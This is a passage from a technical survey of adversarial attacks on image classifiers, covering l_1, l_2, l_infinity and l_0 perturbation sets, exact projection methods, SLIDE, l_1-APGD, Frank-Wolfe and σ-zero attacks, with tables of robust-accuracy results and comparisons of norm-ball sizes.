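Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, solve the closely related problem of finding the scale η at which ηδ has exactly the desired length after clipping. As η grows, each pixel's contribution to the squared length grows with η² until the pixel reaches 0 or 1, and then stays constant. A program can therefore sort the pixels by the scale at which they reach their limits and calculate η directly, whereas earlier noise attacks used a binary search. In the example, the first pixel stops at 0.1, so 0.01 + 0.09η² = 0.0625 and η = 0.764. Multiplying δ by 0.764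 and clipping gives the exact l_2 projection in the table. The method gives the exact l_2 projection whenever δ is still too long after clipping alone. It also finds η for other finite values of p, but the resulting point usually differs from the projection.

### The exact l_1 projection

For l_1, Croce and Hein combine the two limits in one formula. Let rᵢ be the room that pixel i has in the direction of its change, which is 1 − xᵢ if the pixel rises and xᵢ if it falls. The size of the change after projection is:

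the smaller of |δᵢ| − λ and rᵢ, or zero if |δᵢ| − λ is negative

If clipping alone brings the perturbation within the radius, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the amount that makes the sizes of the changes add up to ε. In the example λ is 0.1, compared with 0.167 for the ball alone. The first pixel can change by only 0.1, which leaves more of the radius for the other pixels, so their changes shrink less.

The calculation needs one sort, and its running time grows as n log n in the number of pixels n, the same as for the ball alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already derived exact solutions for l_1, l_2 and the l_0 count in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*. Croce and Hein learned of this only after a conference had accepted their paper. They added an algorithm for l_1 with an analysis of its running time, and evidence that the difference matters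 to an attack.

Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a longer l_1 perturbation than the exact projection, and under mild conditions gives a shorter one. In simulations with random images and steps that changed fewer than 50 values, this shortcut landed deep inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. An attack that uses the shortcut therefore has trouble reaching parts of the allowed set, including points where the loss may be highest. Using the exact projection in two earlier l_1 attacks and in their own improved the results in almost every case, although the earlier attacks gained only slightly.

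### SLIDE and the steepest step inside the box

An attack that uses the one-pixel steepest step in an l_1 ball makes slow progress. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, designed the sparse l_1 descent attack (SLIDE) to change more pixels at once. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient, and ignore any entry that would push a pixel already at 0 or 1 out of range.
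2. Keep the signs of the largest remaining entries, for example the top 1%, and set the rest to zero.
3. Rescale this vector so that its l_1 length equals the step size, and add it to the perturbation.
4. Project the perturbation onto the l_1 ball.

In a CIFAR-10 image, 1% of the 3,072 values is about 31. Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE did better than the one-pixel step and about as well as EAD, a slower l_1 attack.

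They chose to change many pixels for speed, but Croce and Hein show that the box also partly justifies this choice. Inside the box, the steepest step moves the pixel with the largest gradient entry as far as the box allows, then the pixel with the next largest, until the changes add up to ε. With the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1), the image x from the example and a radius of 0.3, the first pixel rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.2, which raises the linear approximation by 0.8. The one-pixel step would put all 0.3 on the first pixel and, after clipping, raise the approximation by only 0.4.

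If the pixel values are random and uniform between 0 and 1, a step of radius 12 changes about 24.67 values on average. A random pixel has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so 24 pixels would use up the 12. The average is slightly higher because the last pixel usually has more room than the step needs. Croce and Hein also prove a simple lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊3ε⌋ is 3ε rounded down, which gives 18.5 at radius 12.

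The number of values to change in an image depends on its pixels and gradient, so no fixed share suits every case. When Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 networks with five settings, changing 1% of the values worked best on eight networks, 3% on three and 0.1% on one.

### l_1-APGD

Croce and Hein built these ideas into an l_1 version of APGD. It uses the exact projection and changes many values at first, then fewer:

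- The first steps change a fifth of all the values, and the initial step size is ε.
- After every 4% of the steps, the attack counts the values that differ from the original in the best point so far. It divides this count by 1.5 to get the number of values to change next.
- If that number has stopped falling, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best point.

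Another version spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the last 40% in the real ball of radius ε. Each time the radius shrinks, it projects the result onto the smaller set. The points with the highest loss probably lie on the surface of the real ball, where they are hard to reach, but they are inside the larger balls.

With 100 steps at radius 12, this version gave lower robust accuracy than every earlier attack on 11 of the 12 networks. On six of them, it beat the next best attack by more than four percentage points. On the remaining network, which is known for gradient masking, l_1-APGD left robust accuracy at 41.4%, while an l_1 version of the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%.

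Croce and Hein then combined l_1-APGD with FAB and Square Attack as an l_1 AutoAttack. Five of the networks came with published figures for l_1 robustness, which allows a comparison:

| How the network was trained | Published | SLIDE, ten restarts | Five earlier attacks together | l_1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three norms, with generated noise | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Three norms, averaged | 54.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% | 46.8% |
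| Three norms, combined in one attack | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| l_infinity, self-supervised | 81.18% | 19.9% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| l_infinity, contrastive pre-training | 59.63% | 13.9% | 6.9% | 7.6% |

All five published figures were too high, two of them by more than 50 points. The fourth row is less certain than the others because Croce and Hein could not get the original network and trained their own with the published code. The wrong projection can't explain most of the gap in the last two rows, since SLIDE alone brings both networks to 20% or less. The earlier attacks together come within a point of AutoAttack on every row, so careful testing with existing tools would have exposed the overestimates. AutoAttack needs less than half the computation of those attacks and has no settings to choose.

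The better attack made more difference in training. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on ten-step SLIDE samples at radius 12. Around the 4,000th training iteration, its accuracy against l_1-APGD fell to nearly zero while its accuracy against SLIDE stayed high. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can therefore occur with multi-step attacks as well as with single-step FGSM. Having SLIDE change 5% of the values instead of 1% prevented the collapse but gave a robust accuracy of only about 50%. Training on ten-step l_1-APGD gave a robust accuracy of 59.7% under the five earlier attacks, 7.9 points higher than the next best network.

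Croce and Hein suspect that the perturbations SLIDE generates for training all change a similar number of pixels, so the network never learns to resist other perturbations in the ball. They did not test this explanation, but Tramèr and Boneh also saw overfitting when the share of pixels was fixed, and they addressed it by varying the share at random and taking 20 steps.

### Frank-Wolfe attacks

The Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956, avoids projection by never leaving the ball. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, use it as follows:

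1. Compute the gradient g at the current iterate x_t.
2. Find the point v in the ball where the linear approximation is highest. This is the original sample plus the steepest step of length ε, so in the l_infinity norm v = x₀ + ε · sign(g).
3. Move a fraction γ of the way from x_t to v.

The update is x_{t+1} = (1 − γ)x_t + γv. Both x_t and v are in the ball, and a norm ball contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so x_{t+1} is in the ball too.

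If the attack starts from the original sample and γ is 1, it reaches x₀ + ε · sign(g) after one step. This is the same point FGSM produces, so FGSM is a full Frank-Wolfe step from the centre of the ball.

With smaller values of γ, each step also pulls the iterate back towards the original sample. For a pixel with a radius of 8, γ = 0.25 and a gradient that stays positive, the total change goes from 0 to 2, 3.5, 4.6 and 5.5, and approaches 8 without reaching it. BIM with a step of 2 would reach 8 after four steps.

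Chen and colleagues, who also average the gradient over earlier steps (momentum), see this pull as the method's main advantage. In targeted attacks on 250 ImageNet images with a radius of 0.05, Frank-Wolfe and PGD both succeeded every time, but the average l_infinity length of the perturbation was 0.019 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.049 for PGD. The difference was much smaller on MNIST with a radius of 0.3, where the averages were 0.256 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.277 for PGD. A test at a fixed radius does not score shorter perturbations higher, so this advantage matters only to someone who also wants the change to be small. Frank-Wolfe also needed fewer iterations than PGD on ImageNet, 4.8 on average against 8.7, but a version of BIM with momentum needed only 5.0, so most of the gain in speed probably comes from momentum.

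The Frank-Wolfe attack still uses some projection on images, since Chen and colleagues clip each iterate to the pixel range. Avoiding projection onto the norm ball saves little computation in the l_infinity norm, where projection is only clipping. It looks more promising in the l_1 norm, where projection requires sorting but the Frank-Wolfe step needs only the largest gradient entry.

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared Frank-Wolfe with PGD in l_1 balls. Ten steps at a radius of 64/255 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08% with Frank-Wolfe and to 94.19% with PGD. Frank-Wolfe was also about a hundred times faster. But the radius is roughly a fiftieth of the usual 12, so neither attack lowered accuracy much. The PGD version was also a weak baseline because it changed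 nearly every value in the image. They did not test SLIDE or l_1-APGD, and Tramèr and Boneh had found that SLIDE beat an earlier Frank-Wolfe attack. It is therefore still unproven that Frank-Wolfe is a stronger l_1 attack.

Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li (2026), in *Broximal Gradient Descent*, analyse a method between the two. It maximises or minimises the linear approximation over the points in both the allowed set and a small ball around the current iterate. If both balls are l_infinity cubes, each pixel moves by the step size or stops at its limit, exactly as in BIM. Their work is mainly theoretical, but it gives a way to describe BIM's clipped step without mentioning projection.

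### Rounding to whole pixel values

Attack programs usually compute fractional pixel values, while an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Saving the altered image rounds every value, and the saved image may no longer fool the model. Rounding is more likely to undo minimum-norm attacks because they stop just past the decision boundary.

The effect of rounding depends on how thinly the attack spreads its changes. An l_2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 2.3 levels, which rounds to 2. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, the same perturbation length changes each value by only 0.33 levels, so rounding removes the whole perturbation. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the change would remain after rounding.

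Rounding can also move an image outside the ball. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 equals 76.5 pixel levels, and a change of 76.5 may be rounded to 77. This can't happen in an l_infinity ball if the radius and the original pixel values are whole numbers of levels. BIM with the settings of Kurakin and colleagues needs no rounding because it starts from whole values and moves in steps of 1. If the attacker has to deliver an image file, a tester should round the altered image, check its distance from the original and run the model on it again before counting the attack as a success.

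### Measuring the radius after normalisation

Many networks take normalised inputs, calculated by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. ImageNet networks commonly use a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel, so a change of 8/255 in a red pixel becomes a change of about 0.137 in the network's input.

If a tester applies the radius of 8/255 to the normalised values instead, the red channel can change by only 8 × 0.229 = 1.8 levels. The actual radius is less than a quarter of the stated one, so the network looks more robust than it is. The mistake is easy to miss because dividing by a positive number does not change the gradient's sign, so the FGSM pattern is the same but fainter.

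Normalisation also changes the range of valid pixel values. Red values then run from about −2.12 to 2.25, so clipping them to between 0 and 1 would damage the original sample even if the attack added nothing. In the l_2 norm, dividing channels by different standard deviations stretches the ball unevenly, and no single radius converts exactly. The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, and backpropagation converts the gradients.

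## How the choice of norm shapes the adversarial sample

An attack that runs until the loss stops rising usually ends on the surface of the ball. At a peak on the surface, no small permitted move raises the loss any further. The perturbation therefore follows the steepest-step rule for its norm, with the gradient taken at the altered sample instead of the original. Leaving the pixel range aside:

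- In an l_infinity ball, every pixel with a non-zero gradient has moved by the full ε.
- In an l_2 ball, each pixel's change is proportional to its gradient.
- In an l_1 ball, the only pixels that change are those that share the largest gradient, ignoring signs.

An attack that follows the l_1 rule can change more than one pixel, because gradients shift as the image changes. A pixel's gradient may shrink as the pixel moves, until changing a second pixel is just as useful. Once a pixel reaches black or white, it can't move further in that direction, so the attack can use the rest of the radius on other pixels.

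### What a viewer sees

According to *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019), l_0 attacks change a few pixels strongly, l_infinity attacks change all pixels slightly, and l_1 and l_2 attacks do a mix of both.

An l_infinity attack with a radius of 8 levels on a colour image typically raises or lowers each of a pixel's red, green and blue values by 8. This gives the pixel one of eight faint tints, often different from those of its neighbours. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compare such a perturbation to random salt-and-pepper noise. An l_2 perturbation can also cover the whole image, but it changes the pixels with the largest gradients most.

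An l_1 perturbation has a few strong dots, often with many fainter ones. Under an l_0 limit, a changed pixel can go all the way to 0 or 1 in each colour channel. This produces isolated pixels of black, white or a vivid colour such as pure red or cyan. *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes l_0 attacks as easily visible to the naked eye.

### How often l_infinity attacks reach the corners

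A linear function on a cube always has a maximum at a corner. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) uses this to argue that good l_infinity perturbations should lie at corners, where every value has changed by exactly ε. FGSM maximises one linear approximation of the loss, and PGD works through a series of them.

The argument applies to the approximations, not to the loss itself, which can peak inside the ball. So Moon and colleagues also ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using a radius of 8, and found that most of the changes in the resulting perturbations were +8 or −8. They report similar results for ImageNet.

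They then built a black-box attack that tries only corners. It raises some pixels by ε and lowers the rest by ε, then moves pixels between the two groups whenever this increases the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and its ball has about 10⁹²⁵ corners, so the attack can try only a tiny share of them. Still, on 100 images this kind of search found slightly higher losses than PGD, which uses gradients. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020) compared five black-box methods and found that those restricted to corners generally worked better.

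In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial samples that AutoAttack had made with a radius of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of the changes were exactly at the limit, but on ImageNet only 42.23% were. Wang and colleagues cite the CIFAR-10 figure to justify an attack that tries only +ε and −ε, but the ImageNet figure supports that choice much less.

With 70% of the values at the limit, a perturbation is near a corner. Its l_2 length is at least √0.7043, or 84%, of the length at a corner. For the ImageNet figure, the minimum is 65%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a pixel within four levels of black or white cannot always move the full distance.

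### Norms between l_1 and l_2

When p is between 1 and 2, the ball's shape is between the diamond and the disc. As p falls towards 1, the power 1/(p−1) in the steepest-step formula grows and exaggerates the differences between pixels.

The Hoyer measure puts a number on this. For a perturbation with n values it is:

(√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1)

It is 0 if all the changes are the same size and 1 if only one value changes. The table applies it to the steepest steps for the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) used earlier:

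| p | Power of the gradient | Change to a pixel with twice the gradient of another | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 0 | The same | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 times as large | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 times as large | 0.53 |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 10 times as large | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1,024 times as large | 0.998 |

A single step therefore becomes steadily sparser as p approaches 1. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary l_p Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested whether complete attacks do the same. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and attacked nine architectures: three ResNets, two VGG networks, two vision transformers (ViT) and two Swin transformers. Each was trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the flower photographs of Flowers102 and the German traffic signs of GTSRB.

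A radius of 1 allows a different set of changes in each norm, so the attacks were matched by their effect. For each network, dataset and norm, the radius was set to the value at which accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. A network that classified 90% of the unaltered images correctly would then classify 30% of the altered ones correctly.

They measured sparsity with the Hoyer measure and the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. A perturbation scores as sparse on both if a few large changes dominate, even when many other pixels change very slightly. They also designed three measures of smoothness. Two blur the perturbation and record how much it changes, since blurring alters a smooth pattern less than a jagged one. The third measures how well each pixel can be predicted from the values and slopes around it.

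Smoothness rose with p until about p = 1.4, then levelled off. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but both sparsity measures had a local peak near p = 1.3. On adversarially trained networks, this peak was the highest point in the whole range.

To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p at which the lowest of the five scores was highest. This p was usually between 1.3 and 1.5. It clustered around 1.3 for the convolutional networks (the ResNets and VGGs), but varied more for the transformers and was often between 1.4 and 1.5. The averaged curves also use rescaled scores, so they show where sparsity peaks but not whether the peak is large enough to matter.

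Duhme and colleagues used l_1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW) at every higher value, starting with an extra test at p = 1.01. AFW is an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack that respects the pixel range but needs p above 1. A difference between the results at 1 and 1.01 may therefore come from the algorithm and not the norm.

Their account of that difference is inconsistent. They describe the l_1-APGD perturbations as sparser than those of AFW at 1.01 in one passage and as less sparse in another. The plotted shares of changed pixels support the second description for most networks. The plot is better evidence than either passage, but it counts a pixel as changed even if the change is tiny, so it does not measure the same thing as the other two sparsity measures.

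Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak at p = 1.3 mainly to the change of algorithm, but this cannot fully explain it, because AFW produced all the perturbations from p = 1.01 upwards. AFW's use of averaging may also contribute. A Frank-Wolfe perturbation is a weighted average of the points its steps aim at. When p is close to 1, each of these points changes only a few pixels, but if the pixels differ from step to step, the average includes them all. The experiments do not separate these causes, so the peak is best read as a result for this attack on these networks.

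Duhme and colleagues also tested adversarial training, retraining the networks with adversarial samples as 75% of each batch and choosing p at random between 1 and 2 for each sample. Attacks on the retrained networks were less sparse, and with p near 1 they changed almost every pixel. The p that gave the best compromise was generally higher and varied more. For one Swin transformer, it rose from 1.3 to 1.7.

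They conclude that adversarial training protects particularly well against sparse attacks. But part of the effect may come from the matching. A more robust network needs a larger radius before its accuracy falls to a third, and a larger radius drives more pixels to black or white, so the remaining change goes to other pixels.

### The l_0 set

Suppose an image has two pixels and the l_0 limit, k, is 1. The perturbations (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.2, 0.2), is not, because it changes both pixels. The set of allowed perturbations is therefore not convex, whereas every true norm ball is. An attack that averages allowed perturbations, as Frank-Wolfe does, can leave the set.

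*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of l_0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the set of images with at most k changed pixels as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of k pixels. For an image of three grey pixels and k = 2, the set is three flat rectangles that meet at the original sample. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, k = 20 gives more than 10⁴¹ pieces.

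They also work out the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces. For a grey image, each pixel's change can be written as a fraction of the room it has in that direction, and the set contains every valid image for which these fractions add up to at most k. This is an l_1 ball with stretched axes, cut off by the pixel range, which helps explain why l_1 attacks often stand in for l_0 attacks. But the set also contains images in which every pixel changes a little, which the l_0 limit rules out.

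If the loss were linear, the attacker could find the best l_0 perturbation by multiplying the size of each pixel's gradient by how far that pixel can move in the direction that raises the loss, then changing the k pixels with the largest results. Take the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) again, with the original sample (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and k = 2. The possible gains are 0.4, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the attacker changes the second and third pixels. The first pixel has the largest gradient, but it is already nearly white and can rise by only 0.1.

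A real loss is not linear over a pixel's full range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing one more pixel as far as it will go. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

### How σ-zero makes a count usable

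The count itself gives no gradient to follow. Reducing a change from 0.2 to 0.19 leaves the count as it was, and the count falls only when the change reaches exactly zero. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth function:

smooth count = sum over all values of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The function pulls a change of 0.03 towards zero about a thousand times as strongly as a change of 0.5, so it removes small changes and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

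σ-zero minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the smooth count divided by the number of values in the image, which is always between 0 and 1. The second is zero if the network is wrong. If the network is right, it is 1 plus the correct class's lead over the next class. A misclassified input therefore always has a total below 1 and a correctly classified one a total of at least 1. This removes the need for the constant c that Carlini and Wagner have to search for. Starting from the original sample, the attack repeats these steps:

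1. Compute the gradient of the sum, and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move the perturbation against this gradient. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks as the attack goes on.
3. Clip the image to the pixel range.
4. Set every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
5. If the network is now wrong, raise the threshold slightly, which removes more changes. If it is right, lower the threshold.
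6. Keep the adversarial sample with the fewest changed values so far.

Step 4 is essential. When Cinà and colleagues used the smooth count without it, the attack changed every value in the image by a small amount.

They compared σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks, using 1,000 iterations and counting each colour value separately. The table gives the median number of changed values for σ-zero, for FMN and for the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an input that already fools the network and follows the decision boundary towards the original sample:

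| Network | σ-zero | FMN | Brendel and Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 9 | 24 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l_infinity attacks | 11 | 26 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l_1 attacks | 32 | 52 | 34 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against l_infinity attacks | 23 | 58 | 31 |

On the undefended ImageNet network, changing five of about 150,000 values was enough to cause misclassification for half the images. The Brendel and Bethge attack came close to σ-zero on several networks but was far slower, taking 205 seconds per image on one ImageNet network, compared with 2.8 for σ-zero.

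σ-zero does less well when the number of pixels is fixed in advance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares it with sparse-AutoAttack, the current standard for that task. This combines two versions of sparse PGD, which follows gradients, with Sparse-RS, a random search that does not use them. The paper also introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS). At each step, GRS uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap in and out of the changed set, and uses its sign to set each new colour value to 0 or 1. It then runs the network and keeps the swap only if the correct class's lead has shrunk.

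| Robust accuracy after up to 10,000 steps | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l_infinity attacks, 20 pixels | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks, 20 pixels | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet, no defence, 50 pixels | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
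| ImageNet, transformer trained against l_infinity attacks, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% |

The comparison puts σ-zero at somewhat of a disadvantage, because σ-zero looks for the fewest changes instead of the best use of a fixed number. It was also designed to count colour values separately, while this test counts a pixel once and lets all three of its colours change. GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 settings. The gradient is useful for choosing which pixels to try, but not for judging whether a change has worked. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, as sparse PGD does, robust accuracy was 9 to 29 points higher, meaning the attack was weaker.

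### One ball, many possible samples

Within each row of that table, every attack had the same limit on how many pixels it could change, yet in the second row the share of images still classified correctly ranged from 58% to 86%, depending on the attack. Attacks limited to the same norm ball can vary in a similar way, and two studies show by how much.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, measured how close the final perturbations of l_infinity attacks are to a corner of the ball. They divided the l_2 length of each perturbation by ε√n, the maximum the ball allows, so a ratio of 1 means the perturbation is at a corner. The attacks used 20 Frank-Wolfe steps and a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks of three designs. The ratio was close to 1 on adversarially trained networks and clearly lower on ordinary ones, although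 the largest change to any single input value was close to ε in both cases.

The difference comes from how often the gradient changes sign during the attack. Each Frank-Wolfe step moves toward a corner of the norm ball, and the result is a weighted average of those corners. If two steps have equal weight and the gradient changes sign for 10% of the input values between them, the changes to those values cancel out and the rest reach the limit, which gives a ratio of √0.9, or about 0.95. A high ratio therefore means that the gradient's signs hardly changed. With PGD the ratio is less informative about the network, because large enough steps push the changes to their limits anyway.

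The ratio also fell sharply when a network trained on FGSM samples went through catastrophic overfitting. A two-step attack was enough to show the drop, even though it fooled the network only 16% of the time.

Shamir and colleagues explain why perturbations made against ordinary networks look like noise rather than the wrong class. In their account, which resembles Tanay and Griffin's, the shortest way across the decision boundary is nearly perpendicular to the surface on which natural images lie. Moving in that direction makes tiny positive and negative changes all over the image. Adversarial training pushes the boundary further from the training images, and the best direction then runs partly along the surface. This would explain why perturbations made against robust networks partly resemble the class they lead to.

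An l_1 attack can succeed without the few large changes the norm is known for producing. In *How Much Do l_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l_1 radius fixed and capped how much any single value could change. For each of 18 combinations of three attacks (l_1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN) and six ordinary networks, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's normal success rate. That cap was 32/255 or less in every case. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its normal success rate, while the largest change fell by 80%.

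The capped attacks also spread their perturbations over more values. Shirian and colleagues measured this with (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², which roughly counts the values that account for most of the change and is the same quantity that Mehouachi and Jabari apply to gradients. It nearly tripled with the cap. To check that the capped attacks were not simply using less of the radius, Shirian and colleagues compared perturbations of equal l_1 length on an ImageNet network. With l_1-APGD, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to 1,770.

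An attack fools the network more often when it applies the cap during its search than when the cap is applied afterward. On CIFAR-10, l_1-APGD fooled the network on 92% of images when it searched under a cap of 16/255, but on only 47% when its finished perturbations were trimmed to the same cap. For FMN, the rates were 92% and 4%.

Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. On two transformers trained against l_infinity attacks, l_1-APGD could not keep 95% of its success under any of the caps. SLIDE kept 95% of its success on the same two networks with caps of 64/255 and 4/255.

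On an ordinary ImageNet transformer, l_1-APGD fooled the network on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that the cap allows was already in the l_1 ball, so the uncapped attack had missed adversarial samples that it was allowed to return. The norm and radius determine which samples an attack may return, but which one it finds depends on the algorithm and the model.

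## How balls of different norms compare in size

For CIFAR-10 images, the usual radii are 8/255 (about 0.031) in the l_infinity norm, 0.5 in l_2 and 12 in l_1. Comparing two of these balls requires measuring the same perturbation in both norms, because the radii aren't directly comparable.

### Inequalities between the norms

For any perturbation δ:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁

The l_∞ length is the largest |δᵢ|. Its square is one of the terms in the sum of squares, so the l_2 length is at least the l_∞ length. Squaring |δ₁| + … + |δₙ| gives the sum of squares plus products such as 2|δ₁||δ₂|, which are never negative, so the l_1 length is at least the l_2 length. All three lengths are equal when only one entry is non-zero.

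The limits in the other direction depend on the number of entries, n:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖_∞ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖_∞

The l_2 limit holds because the squared l_2 norm is a sum of n squares, none of which exceeds the square of the l_∞ norm. The l_1 limit is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a perturbation of fixed l_2 length has the greatest l_1 length when all its entries have the same absolute value.

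At equal radius ε, the l_infinity ball therefore contains the l_2 ball, which contains the l_1 ball. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) gives this as the reason many studies use the l_infinity norm. This is a weak reason, because anyone who prefers the l_2 norm can choose a larger radius. An l_2 ball of radius √n · ε contains the l_infinity ball of radius ε, and so does an l_1 ball of radius nε.

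Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, state the general condition. If p is less than q, neither ball contains the other when:

ε_q < ε_p < n^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q

### The three usual balls for CIFAR-10

With n = 3,072, a corner of the l_infinity ball has an l_2 length of √n × ε = 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74 and an l_1 length of n × ε = 3,072 × 0.0314 = 96.4. At a random point in the ball, the average squared change is ε²/3, so the l_2 length is about 1.0, and the l_1 length is about 48. Even a random point in the l_infinity ball is therefore far outside the l_2 and l_1 balls.

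| Perturbation | l_infinity length (limit 0.031) | l_2 length (limit 0.5) | l_1 length (limit 12) | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | l_infinity only |
| One value changes by 0.1, the rest by 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 24.2 | l_2 only |
| Twelve values go from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | l_1 only |
| One value changes by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | All three |

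Each ball includes perturbations that both of the others exclude, so none contains another.

The balls can also be compared by volume. A cube with the same volume as the l_infinity ball has sides of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the l_2 ball and 0.021 for the l_1 ball. In 3,072 dimensions, this gives the l_infinity ball more than 10⁶⁹⁰ times the volume of the l_2 ball. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, propose training on the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, and name l_infinity and l_1 for the usual radii. By the standard formulas, however, the second-largest ball is l_2. Still, l_1 was probably the better choice, because an attacker needs only one point in the ball that fools the network, and many networks trained on l_infinity samples are most vulnerable to l_1 attacks.

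### The same picture at a higher resolution

Suppose a program enlarges a picture by replacing each pixel with a block of k × k copies, and enlarges the perturbation in the same way. The largest change stays the same, the l_2 length grows by a factor of k and the l_1 length by k². To allow the same visible change, the radii have to grow too:

| Image size | Values | l_infinity radius | l_2 radius | l_1 radius |
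|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 8/255 | 1 | 48 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 3.5 | 588 |

Jiang and Singh list the standard ImageNet radii as 4/255, 2 and 255. Scaled down to 32 × 32 pixels, the last two equal 0.29 and 5.2. All three ImageNet radii therefore allow roughly half as much change per value as their CIFAR-10 counterparts, although the last two are much larger numbers before scaling.

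*Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) says that researchers often prefer the l_infinity norm for images because it does not depend on resolution. The paper also mentions dividing the l_2 length by n, but warns that this can understate the change in large images. Dividing by √n avoids this because it gives the root-mean-square change per value, which stays the same when the image is enlarged.

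When an image is enlarged by copying its pixels, an attacker may gain even if the l_infinity radius stays fixed, because the copies of a pixel can change independently. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found such a gain in their experiments.

### Robustness in one ball but not another

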